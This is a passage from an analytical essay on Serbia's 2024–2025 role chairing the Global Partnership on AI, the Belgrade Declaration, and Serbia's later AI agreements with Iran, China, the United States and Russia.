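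Two other projects, a study of AI agents and work on voluntary company reports under the Hiroshima process, have no obvious source in the declaration beyond its general language on risk. Labour, intellectual property, biotechnology, gender and disability do not appear among the key projects, though GPAI may be working on them elsewhere. The OECD's existing plans explain the 2026 list at least as well as the declaration does.

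The clause on new members is easier to check. According to the OECD, Malta and Saudi Arabia were the first countries to join after Belgrade. Malta, as an EU member state, had voted to approve the declaration in December 2024, fourteen months before it joined GPAI.

Neither new member belongs to the OECD, so the two admissions raised the number of non-OECD members in GPAI from six to eight. Saudi Arabia is also GPAI's first Arab member, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership*. In the same article, Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, said membership would help extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East. He added that his country had submitted over 60 policies to the OECD's AI policy database, the third-largest contribution in the world.

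The accessions of Malta and Saudi Arabia did much less for the poorer countries that ministers had in mind. The International Monetary Fund classes Saudi Arabia as an "emerging economy", but both countries are high-income, so neither meets the "low and middle-income" description that ministers used in July 2024. Both governments' stated reasons for joining concerned their own standing and business prospects more than global divides. The Government of Malta's *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) mentions benefits for start-ups, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) mentions foreign investment.

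GPAI cannot admit countries that do not apply, and its annual fee is small for a government. Poorer countries may find it harder to supply the required AI experts, or may see too little benefit in joining a body that has no money to give them.

Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so it also fits awkwardly with the declaration's opening clause, in which ministers reaffirmed individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights as their "shared core values". Still, no existing member, including Serbia, blocked its admission.

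## What did the role do for Serbia's diplomatic position?

The role gave Serbia a prominent place among mostly Western governments from the Belgrade summit in December 2024 to the end of 2025, but there is little sign that it brought the country closer to them. Serbia signed an AI memorandum with Iran less than two months into its year as co-chair. In 2026 it signed another with China, helped found a Chinese-led AI organisation, and then joined a US-led AI partnership.

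### The government's case

Tanjug (2024) reported that Begović called the adoption of the Belgrade Declaration a major diplomatic success for Serbia. Her main reason was that 44 countries had adopted a text "put forward by our country", which she said gave it "weight and value".

This is fair as a claim about diplomatic skill, since any one of those countries could have blocked the text and Begović had to secure agreement despite disputes over UNESCO and gender. It is weaker as a claim about influence, because the declaration does not commit anyone to anything.

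Her ministry, NITRA, called the summit the largest international gathering in Serbia since Belgrade celebrated the 60th anniversary of the Non-Aligned Movement in 2021, about three years earlier. Yugoslavia was a founder of the movement, a group of states that stayed out of the Cold War blocs, and Belgrade hosted its first summit in 1961.

Foreign Minister Marko Đurić has made the broadest case, saying that Serbia wanted to be among the leaders in responsible AI by relying on knowledge, innovation, "science diplomacy" and international co-operation. The headline of the Government of Serbia's *Научна дипломатија један од стратешких инструмената српске спољне политике* calls science diplomacy one of the strategic instruments of Serbian foreign policy.

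These are all claims about standing. They don't identify anything that another government did for Serbia because it had chaired GPAI.

### What the office gave Serbia

Serbia belongs to neither the EU nor the OECD, so it usually attends as a guest when Western governments discuss technology policy. As an EU candidate, it is expected to adopt EU rules on AI that it had no vote on. In GPAI it has the same say as any other member. Since the merger, this has included the power to block a decision.

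Serbia would have had that power without the chairmanship, because it comes with membership. The chairmanship added control over procedure, which Begović used in Belgrade to keep the negotiated text and settle how members would adopt it. Serbia was the second non-OECD country to preside over GPAI, after India.

The chairmanship also gave Serbia access to senior foreign officials. At the summit it hosted Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, alongside ministers from India and France, which a small country outside the OECD doesn't often do. In the opening speech that the OECD published, Cormann addressed Brnabić as "my dear friend", though such courtesies are easy to offer.

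### The 2025 co-chairmanship

Serbia's year as co-chair began in Paris. On 9 February 2025, the day before France's AI Action Summit, France hosted a GPAI ministerial meeting with Serbia and Slovakia. It drew over 50 ministers, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. They came from GPAI, OECD and EU countries and from 20 other states that France had invited. The conclusions were presented by Macron and Trudeau, who had proposed GPAI's forerunner in 2018, and by Cormann, the head of the OECD, so the most visible part went to them rather than to the new co-chairs.

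A country outside the OECD might value GPAI partly because participation could help it join the OECD. Romania was seeking membership, and its minister called taking part in the meeting "another important step" towards it. Serbia could hope for a similar benefit, although India, a founding member of GPAI, is still outside the OECD.

Serbia then signed the main summit's declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). This is weak evidence of which side Serbia was on, because the signatories include 36 of the 44 countries then in GPAI, as well as China. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The statement acknowledges UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which suggests that Serbia was not among the countries that had objected to mentioning it in Belgrade.

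Just over two weeks later, on 27 February, Serbia signed a memorandum with Iran on AI co-operation. Dejan Ristić, then minister of information and telecommunications, signed for Serbia, according to *Srbija i Iran se tehnološki približavaju, Vašington bi mogao da reaguje*, Komarčević's report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), a broadcaster that the US government funds.

GPAI's membership conditions do not forbid agreements with non-members, but new members are expected to promote AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad. Serbia's memorandum with Iran fits poorly with that expectation. How serious the conflict is depends on what the two governments do under the memorandum.

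#### The Bratislava summit

The year's main event was supposed to be a GPAI summit in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November. Slovakia described the plan to other EU governments in a May note, *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The first day would cover computing power, energy, data and models, and the second would cover investment, safety, agriculture and jobs. GPAI's ministerial Council would meet and adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" to guide the partnership's work in 2026. Serbia and Slovakia, as a "Ministerial Bureau", would advise on the summit's organisation and substance.

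An event did take place on those dates, but much of it was about education. Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, describes a Bratislava AI Forum from 24 to 26 November that included a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education, and an OECD forum on education and skills. Cedefop mentions neither a GPAI Council meeting nor a declaration. This omission is weak evidence on its own, because a training agency had little reason to report on GPAI's business, and the high-level summit could have been the planned GPAI summit under another name.

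Ministers probably adopted no declaration in Bratislava. The stronger evidence for this comes from February 2026, when GPAI's co-chairs still cited the Belgrade Declaration, the latest on the OECD's list. A Bratislava text written to guide that year's work would have been the natural one to cite. It is less clear whether the Council met there, since it could have met without issuing a text.

If the Bratislava meeting produced no declaration, the main ministerial text associated with Serbia's chairmanship dates from the month before its term as co-chair began. Serbia would not deserve most of the blame, though, because it did not host that meeting.

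Singapore and South Korea were the next co-chairs. Every pair since the merger has included one country from outside the OECD: India in 2024, Serbia in 2025 and Singapore in 2026. This pattern is a good sign that the promise of equal footing is being kept, but it also suggests that Serbia was chosen partly for balance, and not only because of any particular confidence in it.

### China and the new organisation in Shanghai

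Serbia moved closer to China on AI within months of leaving the chair. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI co-operation in Beijing on 25 May 2026, according to Katić's RFE/RL report *'Budućnost' Srbije na testu*.

On 16 July Serbia became one of 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that China had proposed a year earlier. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO aims to promote international co-operation on AI and its global governance, in line with the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

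WAICO differs from GPAI most clearly in whom it admits. GPAI requires members to accept the OECD AI Principles. WAICO's founding agreement allows open participation without conditions based on values or systems of governance, according to Developing Telecoms. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act.

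Another GPAI member, Brazil, also signed, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026).

Other GPAI members besides Serbia and Brazil may have signed the agreement, but not many. *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026), a Reuters report in ThePrint, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus 10 African and 12 Asian countries that it does not name. That makes 28, and the 29th is presumably China. If so, Serbia and Brazil were the only GPAI members in Europe and the Americas to sign. Any others must be among the unnamed African and Asian countries, and Senegal is GPAI's only African member.

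By the same count, Serbia, Russia and Belarus were the only European founders. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Serbian officials spoke warmly of the relationship with China. Boris Bratina, by then the minister of information and telecommunications, told the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in August that China played "a unique and visionary role" in AI. In the interview, published by People's Daily Online as *China at forefront of AI innovation, Serbian minister says* (2026), he said that scientific co-operation between the two countries was growing exponentially and that he hoped for joint laboratories in software and biotechnology. A minister was unlikely to be critical in a written interview with Chinese state media, but Bratina also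 praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which concerned the field in which Serbia had just held office.

The co-operation already includes manufacturing. The robotics company AGIBOT has begun making humanoid robots in western Serbia as part of a Chinese-Serbian venture, according to Bozic Kraincanic in *As US Bans Chinese Robots, Serbia Launches Mass Humanoid Production*. The Serbian government claimed that the robots could appear in its military within weeks.

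### Washington and Brussels respond

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling partner countries to choose between the American and Chinese camps. The letter concerned Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), adding that membership could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

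The draft was addressed to the 35 governments that had signed a looser US text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, in June. Serbia had not yet signed it. *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (Lazarus, 2026, in Fortune) described the aim as starving China of the chips, models and minerals it needs to compete.

The US was more restrained in commenting on Serbia itself. When RFE/RL asked about Serbia's AI ties with China, the State Department declined to comment on them directly but said Serbia's economic opportunities would depend on the political decisions and partnerships it chose now, according to N1's *SAD i EU upozoravaju Srbiju zbog približavanja Kini u oblasti veštačke inteligencije* (14 September 2026).

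N1's headline says that both the United States and the EU warned Serbia, which overstates the European Commission's part. In the Albanian version of the RFE/RL report, Katiq's *SHBA-ja paralajmëron Serbinë për afrimin me Kinën në fushën e IA-së*, a Commission spokesperson said that Serbia, an EU candidate since 2012, had committed to bring its laws into line with EU rules on AI. The concern that deeper integration with Chinese technology could complicate this later came from the EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's own think tank.

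Serbia next turned towards the United States. Đurić signed the AI Opportunity statement during the UN General Assembly session in New York, according to the Government of Serbia's *Србија се придружила партнерству за развој и примену вештачке интелигенције*. The public broadcaster, RTS, described this on 1 October as Serbia joining America's partners, in *Србија међу партнерима САД у развоју и примени вештачке интелигенције*. Đurić was then in a caretaker government, so a successor will have to decide how much importance to give the signature.

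He did not have to give up much to sign. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports light regulation, private investment and joint work on energy, minerals and chips. It contains intentions rather than obligations and does not mention China. Signing it does not make Serbia a member of Pax Silica, which has its own declaration. The United States and 34 other countries first signed the statement at a Pax Silica summit in June, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

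Serbia now belongs to three AI groupings with quite different ideas of what their members have in common.

| | GPAI | WAICO | AI Opportunity Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia's entry | November 2022 | July 2026 | Reported October 2026 |
| Led from | OECD secretariat in Paris, with rotating chairs | Shanghai | Washington |
| Form | Intergovernmental body without binding obligations | Intergovernmental organisation founded by treaty | Joint statement of intentions |
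| Common ground | OECD AI Principles, democracy, human rights | UN Charter, with no conditions on values or systems of governance | Entrepreneurship, innovation, rule of law |

Serbia kept its other ties after the American signature. On 10 October a Serbian state secretary told Russian state media that Serbia was developing its own AI model, taking account of Russian and Chinese experience, according to RIA Novosti's *Сербия создает собственную модель ИИ, учитывая опыт России и Китая* (2026). Komarčević reported that Serbia was also deepening its AI ties with Iran while the US Senate discussed sanctions on Serbian officials over co-operation with Russia, China and Iran. Meanwhile, large American companies were working on AI in Serbia.

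### Did the chairmanship anchor Serbia?

Some evidence supports the favourable view that the chairmanship secured Serbia's place among the states committed to the OECD AI Principles. Serbia accepted the principles, endorsed a declaration on democracy and human rights, and chaired a group of governments that would notice if it abandoned these commitments. GPAI also has no rule against joining other organisations, so founding WAICO broke no promise.

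Serbia had already accepted the principles when it joined GPAI in 2022, and the chair added no further commitments. If the role had constrained Serbia's diplomacy, Serbia would probably have been more careful about its partners while holding it. Instead, it signed an agreement with Iran in February 2025. Serbia might have moved even closer to China without GPAI, but that is hard to test.

The other reading, that GPAI was one tie among several in a policy of balancing between powers, fits the events better. Between February 2025 and October 2026 Serbia made or announced AI links with Iran, China, the United States and Russia, and it did not drop its links with one side when it added a link with another. On this reading the chairmanship was still useful, because a country that balances also needs good relations with the West.

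I would not attribute all of this to a single strategy, because different ministries handled different partners. Begović's science ministry led on GPAI, the information and telecommunications ministry signed with Iran and praised China, and the foreign minister signed the American statement. Some of what looks like balancing may be ministers each pursuing the opportunities available to them. Serbia is not unusual in having such varied partners. Brazil belongs to both GPAI and WAICO, and Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica.

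The comments from the State Department, the Commission and the EU's think tank were about Serbia's ties with China and do not assess its chairmanship of GPAI. They do show that EU accession puts more pressure on Serbia than GPAI membership does. A country can stay in GPAI while buying its technology from anyone, but joining the EU would require Serbia to apply the EU's AI rules as law.
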